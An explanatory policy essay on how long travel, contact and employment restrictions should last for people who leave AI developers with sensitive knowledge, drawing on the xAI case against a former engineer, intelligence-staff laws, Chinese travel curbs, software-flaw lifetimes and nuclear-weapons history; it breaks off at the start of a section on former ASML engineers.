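# How Long to Restrict People Who Have Held Sensitive AI Knowledge

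## What post-access restrictions are and why their length is disputed

A post-access restriction is a limit on a person's travel, contacts or employment that continues after their access to sensitive information has ended. Governments have long placed such limits on intelligence officers and weapons scientists. In 2025 and 2026 a US court and the Chinese government placed similar limits on people who work on advanced artificial intelligence, out of concern that those people could give a rival the methods behind a leading model. There is no agreed way to decide how long such a limit should last.

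### Three kinds of limit, and some things that resemble them

An employment limit bars a person from certain jobs or employers. A contact limit bars them from dealing with certain people, or from discussing a certain subject with them. A travel limit stops them from leaving the country, or requires them to ask permission first.

One document can contain more than one of these. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of taking trade secrets to a new job at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025). It barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor,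 which is an employment limit. It also barred him from communicating about generative AI with those companies' staff, suppliers, consultants or customers, which is a contact limit. Both limits were to last until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in Li's possession had been deleted, and the whole order would expire on 7 October 2025 unless extended.

A separate paragraph of the order forbade Li to possess, use or disclose xAI's confidential information. This is a confidentiality duty, which bars a person from disclosing particular information but leaves them free to travel and work. Such duties often have no end date. Li had already signed an agreement containing one in February 2024.

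Employers would have little reason to ask for more than that promise if every departing engineer kept it, but a breach is hard to detect and harder to prove. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes how hard it is to show that a particular stolen file or method shaped anything inside a leading AI model. xAI also sued OpenAI, and in June 2026 Judge Lin dismissed that case for the second time. She held that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). On that reasoning, much depends on the employee, who has to judge mid-conversation which parts of their experience are secret. A post-access restriction avoids this problem of proof, because an employer can find out where someone works far more easily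 than what they say there. But it falls just as heavily on people who would have kept the secret anyway.

A reporting duty is weaker than a restriction because it requires a person to tell an authority what they are doing but leaves them free to do it. US law on former intelligence staff began with a reporting duty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs* describes a rule that required people with clearance for information from intelligence sources to report any job with a foreign government entity for up to two years after leaving. Congress added bans in 2022. Under section 3073a of the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, people who have held certain intelligence posts may not do security-related work for any foreign government, or for a body that such a government controls or mainly finances, for 30 months. The ban is permanent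 for six countries, including China and Russia. The reporting duty remains in force alongside the bans, with no end date. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees*, a notice to people who have left its intelligence office, therefore tells them to report such jobs both during and after the restricted period.

A knowing and wilful breach of either duty can bring up to five years in prison. The prison term is a punishment, so its length should depend on how serious the offence was. A post-access restriction is based on what a person knows and does not require wrongdoing, so the justification for it weakens as that knowledge loses value. Some measures have features of both. Chinese rules in force since 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express'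 *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). The limits on Li are another example, since an accusation of theft prompted them but the court had not yet decided whether he was liable for anything.

### Who imposes them, and on whom

Employers impose these restrictions through contracts. A non-compete is a contract term that bars a former employee from working for competitors for a set period. During garden leave, a departing employee stays away from work and from competitors but remains employed and draws a salary. A non-compete may be unpaid, which makes a large practical difference to the employee.

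Courts act by injunction, an order to do something or refrain from it, usually at an employer's request. States can pass laws, as Congress did for intelligence staff, or send orders to particular people. Chinese agencies did the latter when they told leading AI staff at private firms to seek approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Chinese law also provides for a declassification period after a person leaves secret work, during which their employment and travel abroad stay restricted.

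US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The rule is tied to the technology and applies equally to people still in their jobs, so it is not a post-access restriction. A former engineer could still break it by explaining a controlled method to a foreign colleague at a new job.

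In AI, the people most likely to face restrictions are the researchers who devise new methods and the engineers who make them work on thousands of chips at once. Security staff may know little about training models but a lot about where a company stores them and how an intruder might reach them. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, can also learn a lot. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects their work to require structured access to the model and perhaps to its weights. Officials who oversee several developers may learn the secrets of more than one.

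An employer's non-compete does not bind evaluators or officials who never worked for it, so limits on them need some other legal basis. One possible model is in the US Code, which covers employees, contractors and staff on loan from other bodies, and under which the head of each agency identifies posts by their level of access. Access seems a better guide than job title, because a junior engineer with access to the main training code may know more that is useful to a rival than a vice-president does.

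### What leaves in a file and what leaves in a head

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that software uses to turn an input into an output. To make one, a developer first collects and filters data such as text, computer code and images. During pre-training, a program then works through the data on many chips, adjusting the weights a little at a time until the model is good at predicting what comes next. Post-training adjusts the weights further so that the model follows instructions, works through problems and refuses some requests.

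Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes developing an advanced model as an immense effort by many teams, which gives many people access to the weights. According to Belfield, the most capable models take months to train and use a large fraction of a company's computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose weights stay private, at hundreds of millions of dollars.

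That money is spent to produce the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes an earlier definition under which the weights uniquely represent the computing, data and algorithmic work behind a model, so that in some cases a thief could make full use of the model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. Nobody can memorise a large model's weights, however. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on models that include those with at least two trillion weights, and some Chinese models are already that large, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Reciting two trillion numbers at one a second would take more than 63,000 years.

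Weights, training data and the exact text of most source code can therefore leave a company only as files. Access controls, activity logs and forensic searches are the right tools against that kind of loss. Restricting someone's next job does little about a file they have already copied. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it said the industry's security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

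The sensitive knowledge people can carry in their heads is mostly algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make an AI model cheaper to train or more capable. Such a secret may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation, like the proportions in which to mix different kinds of data or a change to the rule by which training adjusts the weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) names research ideas alongside weights as the main sensitive information in AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that algorithmic secrets could let others train powerful models with fewer resources. They add that companies increasingly keep these methods unpublished for commercial reasons, and that protecting them has probably received less attention than protecting weights.

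People also carry tacit knowledge, which is skill learned by doing that is hard to write down and spreads mainly when the people who have it move. For example, an engineer may be able to tell from the early behaviour of a training run that it will fail. Negative knowledge is knowing which approaches have been tried without success, and it can spare a rival months of expensive computing on one of them.

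Deleting files doesn't erase this knowledge from a person's memory. The US District Court for the Northern District of California tied the end of the limits on Li to the deletion of xAI's information. That is a sensible end point for files, but it doesn't help decide how long to restrict a person because of what they remember.

### Why some argue for years and others for months

The argument for long limits starts with secrets that have stayed useful for decades. Governments still guard details of nuclear weapon design that their scientists worked out in the 1940s and 1950s. Barnett and Scher suggest studying the Manhattan Project, and how states keep former spies from defecting, as precedents for protecting algorithmic secrets. If important AI methods stay useful as long as weapon designs have, a restriction of one or two years only delays their loss.

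Employers make a related claim about the value of their secrets. xAI claimed in its complaint against Li that the secrets could save competitors "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort", as quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*. This is a litigant's own estimate, so it should carry limited weight. It is also the wrong measure for setting the length of a restriction, because a method that took years to find may still appear in someone else's paper next month, and restricting the person who knew it would then protect nothing.

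The argument for short limits rests mainly on that possibility. AI developers replace many of their methods within months, and other groups publish them or find them independently. Chinese companies in particular have won trust by publishing their models' weights and architectures (the layout of a model's computations), as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) describes. China's proposed export controls would not cover research already in the public domain. But if developers publish less, or governments stop them from publishing, secrets will last longer than recent experience suggests.

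Two measures help make the disagreement more exact. The half-life of a secret is the time after which there is an even chance that the information no longer gives a rival anything new, whether because the rival found it, somebody published it or a better method replaced it. Lead time is a narrower measure of how long a rival would need to reach the same result lawfully and without help. If someone's knowledge has a half-life of six months, a two-year limit probably protects something worthless for most of its term. If the half-life is twenty years, the same limit would end while the secret was very likely still valuable.

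Rapid progress makes secrets go out of date sooner, but it may also make them more valuable while they last if a lead of a few months matters a great deal. That would favour limits that are strict and brief. Rapid progress also makes restrictions harder on the people under them, since a researcher kept out of the field for two years may return with badly dated skills. An authority can later shorten a limit that is too long, though it cannot give back the time already lost. If a limit is too short and a rival learns the secret, nobody can undo the disclosure.

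Much of the dispute comes from assuming that all AI knowledge stays sensitive for the same length of time. Both sides may be right about different things that the same person knows. An engineer could remember both a training method that will be obsolete within months and a weakness in the company's security that nobody will fix for years.

### When the count should start

The length of a restriction is best measured from the last-access date, the day a person last had access to the sensitive information. This date can be earlier than the day they leave the job.

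Suppose an engineer works on pre-training methods until 1 March 2025, then moves to a team that builds billing software, and the company withdraws her access to research. She resigns a year later. If the company counts a twelve-month limit from her resignation, she cannot join a competitor until March 2027, two years after she last saw the research. If it counts from the last-access date, the limit has run out by the day she leaves, though her knowledge is the same age in either case. Congress took the second approach for intelligence staff. Under the US Code, the 30-month restriction begins when a person leaves the sensitive post, even if they move to another post at the same agency.

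Likewise, if access ends on the first day of garden leave, the months at home count towards the restriction.

A practical objection to starting the restriction when access ends is that this date is harder to establish than a resignation date. Access may continue after a transfer, through permissions that nobody removed or conversations with the old team. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a dedicated team that continuously supervises who has access to which part of the model infrastructure and how each person uses it, and logs of that sort would usually settle the date. Without them, an employer will be tempted to use the departure date instead, which keeps the employee restricted for longer because the employer kept poor records.

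Practice in 2026 ranges from no restriction to approval requirements with no published end date. An engineer who leaves a developer in California, where the law voids most non-competes, may owe it only a duty of confidentiality. By September, China had extended its travel-approval requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

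## Sorting what a departing person knows

The first step in setting the length of a restriction is to list each item the person knows. If an employer sets one length for all its researchers, it has to cover the longest-lasting secret any of them might hold, so it will be too long for most of them. A list narrows the argument to the few items that a restriction could protect.

### Making the list

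Before listing what a departing person will still remember, an organisation takes other exit steps, most of which deal with files and accounts. The Tasmanian Department of Premier and Cabinet's *PESEC-3* (2025), a policy on people leaving government agencies, requires agencies to withdraw access, recover their property, tell leavers about their continuing obligations and manage the risk that remains. For AI developers, *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by the lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, recommends collecting devices, checking security logs and obtaining a sworn certification on exit.

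Each item should be narrow enough that someone could name the event that would end its sensitivity. "Pre-training methods" is too broad, because textbooks cover some of them and others may stay secret for years. "The proportions of code and ordinary text in the model now in training" is about right. Each item also needs its own last-access date, since a person may have left one project long before another.

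A list of what a departing person knows can start with project records and access logs. These show what the person could have seen, which is usually more than they read and far more than they remember. A conversation with them will shorten the list, and may add things they overheard. The employer shouldn't decide the contents alone, because it has a reason to call everything secret, just as the employee has a reason to call everything common knowledge. Someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the answer could settle disputed items. The finished list would be useful to a rival, so each entry should identify the item to people who already know it without explaining it to anyone else.

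Good security shortens the list of sensitive things a departing person knows. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND (2026), treats compartmentalisation as the central principle for protecting unpublished methods. Compartmentalisation means giving people only the parts of the work they need, so that fewer of them know the whole. An employer has less reason to restrict a departing engineer who saw only one part of a training recipe.

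### What ends the sensitivity of each item

| Class of knowledge | What ends its sensitivity | What suits it best |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | Revocation | Technical fix |
| Security arrangements | Redesign or rebuilding | Confidentiality duty, with a technical fix where possible |
| Algorithmic secrets and training recipes | Publication, independent discovery or replacement by something better | Time limit |
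| Negative knowledge | Publication, a rival's own failed attempt, or a change that makes the approach work | Time limit |
| Data sources | Disclosure of the source or replacement of the data | Confidentiality duty |
| Product and research plans | Release or abandonment | Confidentiality duty |
| Unrepaired weaknesses in software or model safeguards | Repair, or withdrawal of the product | Technical fix |
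| Hazardous findings from evaluations | Repair for many cyber findings; often nothing foreseeable for biological ones | Confidentiality duty with no end date |
| Government-classified information | Official declassification | The duty that the government already imposes |
| Tacit knowledge | No single event; it spreads and dates gradually | Usually nothing |

Employers can make some of what a departing employee knows harmless. Changing a password takes minutes, so remembering an old one is no reason to keep anybody out of a job. Repairing a weakness in software, or in the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, can take much longer, and sometimes nobody yet knows how to do it. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Security Priorities* that a vulnerability found today may still become irrelevant within months as models and their uses change. A weakness in a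 model whose weights are public is an exception, because the developer cannot recall the copies. If a restriction lasted until the weakness was repaired, an employer could prolong it by delaying the repair. A confidentiality duty protects the information in the meantime and burdens the employee much less.

Knowledge of security arrangements can stay useful much longer than a password. Someone who knows which doors have alarms, or how a company moves its weights between buildings, will still know it after the company closes their account. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI developers against the most capable states, classes the construction of secure facilities as something to plan years in advance, so an employer cannot rebuild one whenever somebody resigns. A non-compete does little to protect this knowledge, because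 thieves and intelligence services are the ones who want it, and a competitor that trains its own models lawfully has no use for it. If the risk justifies any restriction after access ends, it is probably a limit on foreign contact.

A time limit makes most sense for algorithmic secrets, because nobody can revoke or repair them. When they stop being secret is outside the employee's control, and often nobody announces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind it, so a developer that publishes its weights may give away a secret without publishing a paper. Governments could also keep methods secret for longer, and Barnett and Scher suggest that governments may need to restrict the publication of high-risk ones.

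A training recipe usually contains more than anyone can remember. It has a few ideas, along with hundreds of settings and decisions about the order in which the model sees its data. A former employee will remember the ideas but forget many of the settings, so the inventory should list the parts she could reproduce.

Negative knowledge, or knowledge of what doesn't work, can expire by becoming false. An approach that failed on last year's chips may work on next year's, and a rival who heard about the failure might then be worse off for believing it. Negative knowledge is also the hardest kind to protect with a promise of confidentiality, because an engineer who avoids a bad idea at her new job discloses nothing, yet her employer gets much of the benefit.

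A confidentiality duty is usually enough for data sources and plans. Both consist of facts that a person can avoid mentioning while working normally, such as which publisher licensed its archive or when the next model will appear. Plans also tend to stop being secret at a known point, because the release makes them public. If the company abandons a project, what the employee knows about it may become negative knowledge, and the entry should move to that class.

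A commercial secret stops being sensitive once it is published, but publishing a hazardous finding can make it more dangerous. Suppose an evaluator learns that a model gives serious help with one stage of making a biological weapon. No foreseeable event would make that finding safe to repeat, and most of those who might misuse it are not AI companies. Barring the evaluator from joining a competitor would therefore achieve little and might keep her away from useful safety work. She should have a permanent duty to keep the finding confidential but remain free to change jobs. Many cyber findings are easier to handle because they stop being dangerous once software makers fix the flaws.

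Government-classified information stays classified until an authorised official declassifies it, even if the employee and the company think it is stale. The inventory should record that the person held such information and which agency is responsible for it. The employer should not set its own restriction period for this information.

### An employer's secrets and a worker's skill

Trade secret law governs how much of their tacit knowledge workers in other industries can use in a new job. It protects information that has commercial value because competitors do not know it, if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Workers remain free to use their general skill and experience, even if they gained them at the employer's expense. Without that freedom, an experienced engineer could hardly change jobs within her own field.

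No precise line separates secrets from skill. Knowledge looks more like a secret if it is specific and came from one employer's unpublished work, and more like skill if most experienced people in the field have it or would pick it up in any similar job. Counihan and colleagues list model architectures, training data and optimisation methods among the trade secrets that set AI companies apart, and advise employers to define their confidential information clearly. But these labels are too broad to separate secrets from skill. "Optimisation methods", for example, covers both techniques that every graduate student learns and techniques that only one company knows.

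An engineer watching a model's error fall during training might notice something odd in the curve and know from experience that the run will collapse in a day or two. Anyone who has supervised enough large runs may develop this sense, so it is general skill. But if her team studied two hundred failed runs and found that collapse almost always follows when a certain measurement passes a certain value, the measurement and the value can be a trade secret. They are specific, the company paid for them, and she could write them down.

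But her intuition came partly from those same two hundred runs, so she will keep noticing the curve even if she never tells a new employer the number. A rule that treated this noticing as disclosure would be artificial and would in practice bar her from the occupation. It is better to list the number and leave out the intuition.

Knowledge that a rival's approach is a dead end is harder to sort. Under US law, the results of costly research can be a trade secret even if they show only that something does not work. Suppose an engineer's old employer spent four months finding that a certain architecture stops improving at large scale, and she then joins a company that is about to try it. If she reports the test, she discloses a secret. If she argues against the architecture from published theory, she is using her skill, although the secret test is what makes her so sure. If she keeps quiet,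 she watches her colleagues waste months of work. Under a confidentiality duty, she has to choose among these options in a meeting, and nobody can check her reasons. For this kind of knowledge, a short time limit is probably kinder to her and safer for the old employer.

An employer that wants to list a dead end should also be able to point to the experiment behind it. "That approach will never work" is an opinion, and engineers across the industry hold many such opinions about each other's methods.

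General skill is off the list because an employer cannot fairly claim it as a secret. But an engineer's skill could matter as much as any secret to a government that wants to keep a rival state from training better models. No particular event ends the value of a skill, so a restriction based on it could last a whole career. A government that wants such a restriction needs to justify it openly as a way to keep the skill from a rival, without calling the skill a secret.

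### How far existing standards help

Version 0.1 of the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force issued in March 2026, ties a person's obligations to their access. SL5, or Security Level 5, is protection that could plausibly defeat the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Under the draft, a developer assigns every position one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the ones the developer has decided need SL5 protection.

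At SenL-1 and SenL-2, staff sign a standard confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors them. At SenL-3, they must also report foreign contacts and face limits on second jobs. At SenL-4, they must also give notice of travel and acknowledge that some operations need two people's approval. Post-employment restrictions appear only at SenL-5, along with special procedures for people with custody of model weights.

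The standard does not specify how long those restrictions should last. It leaves the complete requirements for each level to a separate SenL Framework Document, dated November 2025. An employer therefore cannot justify a particular number of months by citing the standard alone.

It is also unclear whom the top level would cover. If it covers only custodians of weights, it could miss the researchers who leave with the most knowledge, since a custodian cannot memorise the weights and loses her keys when she leaves. But the draft also requires SenL-5 clearance for anyone who enters the secure areas without an escort, and the entire research network is inside those areas. A developer might therefore read the top level as covering either a few custodians or most of its research staff. The RAND framework avoids part of the problem by rating the protection of methods separately from that of weights,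 so a company can aim for a high level on one and a lower level on the other.

General security standards differ on whether employers must specify how long obligations last. The SL5 draft builds on a US government catalogue of controls. One of those controls, reproduced in Cloudaware's *PS-4(1) Personnel Termination*, requires employers to notify leavers of any legally binding post-employment requirements and have them sign an acknowledgement. Germany's C5 criteria for cloud security, as paraphrased in The Art of Service's *C5 (Germany)*, go further and require employers to tell staff which security obligations continue and how long each remains binding. Employers still choose the period, but they can't use a single vague obligation to cover everything.

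Vetting is a separate safeguard, meant to keep untrustworthy people from gaining access to secrets. In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues published an agenda for the AI security field, for which 14 workshop participants scored possible priorities and seven other experts judged how hard each would be. Adapting government background checks for AI staff ranked tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance. The proposed checks would cover a person's finances, foreign contacts and other possible sources of pressure, with further checks during employment but no limits after they leave.

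The US government has moved in the same direction. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to partner with willing AI companies, and listed help with personnel vetting as one form of support.

A clean record might be a reason to waive a restriction or replace it with a reporting duty. It does not affect how long a secret will stay useful, so it should not be used to estimate that period. It also does not prove loyalty. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk from insiders, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

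### An inventory for one engineer

Karin Holt, a hypothetical engineer, joined a hypothetical US developer in 2023 to work on pre-training. The company withdraws her access to research on 30 September 2026. She spends three months on an accounting project and leaves on 31 December to look for work at another AI company. Her inventory has eleven items.

| Item | Last access | What would end its sensitivity | Measure |
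|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Passwords and a hardware key for the training cluster | 30 September 2026 | Revocation, which the company carried out that day | Nothing further |
| 2. How the company stores its weights and which transfers set off an alarm | 31 March 2026 | A redesign planned for mid-2027 | Confidentiality duty |
| 3. A change to the training rule that cuts the computing needed by a tenth | 30 September 2026 | Publication, independent discovery or a better method | Time limit |
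| 4. The proportions of data in the model now in training | 30 September 2026 | Publication, independent discovery or a better mixture | Time limit |
| 5. The measurements at which her team stops a failing run | 30 September 2026 | Publication, independent discovery or a new training method | Time limit |
| 6. A four-month test in which a rival's favoured architecture failed at large scale | 30 November 2025 | Publication, the rival's own test or a change that makes it work | Time limit |
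| 7. The supplier and price of a licensed collection of technical books | 30 June 2026 | Disclosure of the deal or replacement of the data | Confidentiality duty |
| 8. The release date and intended abilities of the next model | 30 September 2026 | Release, planned for February 2027 | Confidentiality duty |
| 9. A flaw in the software that schedules training jobs | 31 August 2026 | Repair, planned for November 2026 | Technical fix |
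| 10. The summary of a biological evaluation, without its methods | 31 May 2026 | Nothing foreseeable | Confidentiality duty with no end date |
| 11. A sense of when a training run is going wrong | 30 September 2026 | Gradual spread through the field | None, as general skill |

Holt never held government-classified information. The inventory should record that too, so that nobody later assumes a longer limit because of her job title.

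The company and Holt disagree about two entries. The company wants a time limit for item 11 because Holt learned to judge training runs on its computers. The reviewer refuses because engineers at several other developers have the same skill, and keeps only the specific measurements in item 5. Holt wants to remove item 6 because many people already doubt the architecture. The reviewer keeps it, having found published doubts but no published test at that scale.

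Item 8 will still be secret when Holt leaves, but hearing of a release two months early would not let a competitor build the model, so a promise of silence is enough. If the company misses its November date for repairing item 9, the remedy is to finish the repair. If durability were the only test, item 10 would justify a lifelong ban, which would be absurd for someone who read a summary.

That leaves items 3 to 6 to be covered by a time limit. Holt's access to items 3 to 5 ends three months before she leaves the company, and she last sees the results of the architecture test (item 6) thirteen months before she leaves.

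## How long secrets have lasted in other fields

A time limit for the four items left on Holt's list should be based on an estimate of how long similar secrets last. Evidence from manufacturing, software and weapons suggests a range from about a year to several decades. Part of that range reflects real differences between secrets. The rest comes from confusing the time until a rival learns a secret with the time until the rival can use it, which may be much later. An attacker can exploit a newly discovered software flaw within weeks, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to test an atomic bomb after a spy had described the American design.

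### What companies learn about their competitors

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned about a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Those figures show when information reached rivals, who might then need much longer to build a factory. A firm also cannot directly observe what its competitors know, so it is probably partly guessing when they found out.

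*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to scientific papers instead. The most common lag before one firm's science turned up in another firm's work was 3.3 years, and the same method gave 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after somebody has read the earlier work, built on it and published the result, so these lags are better evidence of how long people take to use new knowledge than of how long it stays secret.

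An employer that borrows any such figure also has to account for the secret's age. Suppose Holt's team settled the proportions of data in item 4 in March 2026, and rivals typically work out such things within a year. A restriction starting on her last-access date in September could protect the proportions for only about six more months.

### A committee's guess about military secrets

The US Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon on science and technology, estimated that tightly controlled classified information might stay unknown to potential enemies for perhaps five years on average. It said that nobody should rely on keeping vital information secret for more than a year. The estimate came from its Task Force on Secrecy, which was chaired by the physicist Frederick Seitz and included Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the hydrogen bomb.

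The members called this a guess. They consulted senior scientists and officers, including Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the navy's nuclear propulsion programme, but presented no sample of secrets with dates. They also wrote in their summary that classified information is unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, which is hard to reconcile with an average of five. Some members would have preferred complete openness, and a committee more favourable to secrecy might have guessed higher.

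The task force's reasons may be more useful than its number. It thought that capable groups could easily rediscover certain kinds of technical information once they decided it was worth the effort. It saw no case in which anyone had kept a truly important discovery secret, such as the discovery that an atomic bomb could work. It thought detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques were most worth classifying, because they are closer to craft than to science.

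If the same holds for AI, the change to the training rule in item 3 of Holt's inventory would become known to others sooner than the hundreds of settings that make it work well. The change is also the part she can remember, which is a problem for her employer.

### Undisclosed software flaws

RAND researchers Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, had a list of secrets with dates, which the Seitz task force lacked. They studied zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws for which the maker has released no fix, and exploits, the code that takes advantage of those flaws. A private group of exploit developers, whom they call BUSBY, gave them records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016.

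For 127 of these exploits, Ablon and Bogart could measure the time from the group's discovery of the flaw until someone else made it public or the data ended. A flaw found in 2013 and still secret in March 2016 had lasted at least two years, but its full lifetime was unknown. Leaving out such cases would have biased the sample towards short lifetimes, so they used survival analysis, a method common in medical research that counts each case for as long as it was observed.

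The median lifetime was 5.07 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. The study's better-known figure is an average lifetime of 6.9 years. To calculate it, the researchers had to extend the survival curve beyond their data, because many flaws were still secret when the data ended.

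They looked for features that might predict how long a flaw stays secret, such as its type or the operating system it affected, and found none that made a statistically significant difference. With so few cases, they could have missed a real effect. Their data also fitted a model in which the risk of disclosure stays constant as a flaw ages. On that model, a flaw that has stayed secret for five years has the same expected remaining life as a new one.

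Ablon and Bogart also calculated how much of a stockpile would become public in a given period. The median was 5.76 per cent over one year and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. At the one-year rate, a stockpile would take nearly five years to lose a quarter of its flaws, but in the survival analysis this took only 18 months. Part of the difference may be because the one-year rate is a median of many one-year periods, and some years were much worse than others. Either figure can mislead if it is quoted without explaining how it was calculated.

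Logan Brown of Exodus, a company that sells information about such flaws, reported shorter lifespans, about one year on average and three at most, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. In the RAND data, the few exploits that BUSBY had built on flaws bought from outsiders were also short-lived, lasting about 1.4 years on average.

After someone learned of a software flaw, developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days. Software flaws are therefore a poor guide to secrets that are useless without a factory or a large computing cluster.

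The RAND data end in March 2016, before AI systems could do much of the searching for flaws. In 2024 Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable, previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Ablon and Bogart had warned that several researchers using the same techniques could repeatedly find even deeply buried flaws. Attackers and defenders who run similar AI models over the same code are close to doing this, which suggests that such flaws may now stay secret for less time than they did in the RAND data. Gekker and colleagues similarly observed in July 2026 that a new vulnerability may become irrelevant within months.

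It would therefore be unwise to treat 6.9 years as a current figure for widely used software. The true figure has become shorter, but how much shorter is unclear. A new estimate would need dated records from the past few years, but flaws found in that time are too recent to show how many will last a decade.

For Holt, these findings apply most directly to item 9, the software flaw, which needs no time limit. Outsiders can examine commercial software for flaws, but they cannot examine an unpublished training method, so the method might stay secret longer. Rivals working on the same problem may still invent it themselves.

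### Nuclear weapons

Other states built nuclear weapons sooner than one might expect, given that these weapons are the usual precedent for long restrictions. A fission bomb splits heavy atoms, while a thermonuclear bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a much larger one.

| State | First fission test | Years after the US | First successful two-stage thermonuclear test | Years after the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
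| United States | July 1945 | – | November 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | 4 | November 1955 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | 7 | November 1957 | 5 |
| France | February 1960 | 15 | August 1968 | 16 |
| China | October 1964 | 19 | June 1967 | 15 |

The Defense Science Board cited the British and Chinese hydrogen bombs as evidence that secrecy had achieved little, since neither country had been "long delayed". China tested a thermonuclear bomb less than three years after its first fission test.

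The intervals in the table overstate how long the American secrets lasted. They include the years before France and China started their programmes, and the time every state needed to find money and uranium. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the Americans first tested it. The Soviet Union still took four years to test a copy, and spent much of that time obtaining uranium and building reactors to turn it into plutonium.

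Britain's bomb project is a closer parallel to an employee who leaves with only what she remembers. British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war, and in 1946 Congress cut off nearly all cooperation. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. The scientists' memories were evidently still useful several years after they lost access, although Britain also had to build reactors and factories from scratch.

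The Nth Country Experiment, run in the United States in the 1960s, came close to measuring lead time for the design alone. The Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists, working two at a time, to design a nuclear weapon using only public information. They had recent doctorates but no experience with weapons. When they wanted to test something, they described the experiment in writing, and the laboratory's experts told them the probable result. They chose the harder of the two basic designs, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium, and finished in under three years. Experts who reviewed the design concluded that it would probably have worked.

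The physicists did not have to make or shape plutonium, and the laboratory's replies took the place of real tests. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not. Similarly, when an AI company releases a model that can do something new, its competitors often learn that the capability is possible.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with weapon designers to argue that people cannot build a bomb from documents alone. Designers also rely on judgement, which they acquire over years by predicting how a device will behave and comparing the prediction with a test. Even the Soviet Union and Britain, which knew a great deal about the American design, had to work out much for themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped designing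 and testing, this judgement could die with them, and a state that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it.

Their argument suggests that an experienced person can be worth more to a rival than stolen documents, which favours restricting people as well as guarding files. But it also implies that skill fades without practice, which affects how long restrictions should last. A designer who spends ten years away from the work will remember the principles but may have lost much of the judgement that made her valuable.

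How long a secret lasts also depends on which rival it is meant to keep out. Four capable states overcame American nuclear secrecy within twenty years. The same design details may still hinder a poor state or a terrorist group today, which is a good reason to keep them classified. People who cite nuclear secrets as a precedent for AI usually have a large company or a major power in mind as the rival. Against a rival like that, nuclear history suggests that a secret lasts years or perhaps a decade or two, rather than the eighty years for which governments have kept the details classified.

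### Former ASML engineers in China

The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the smallest circuits on computer chips. It has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen. The account rests largely on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project.

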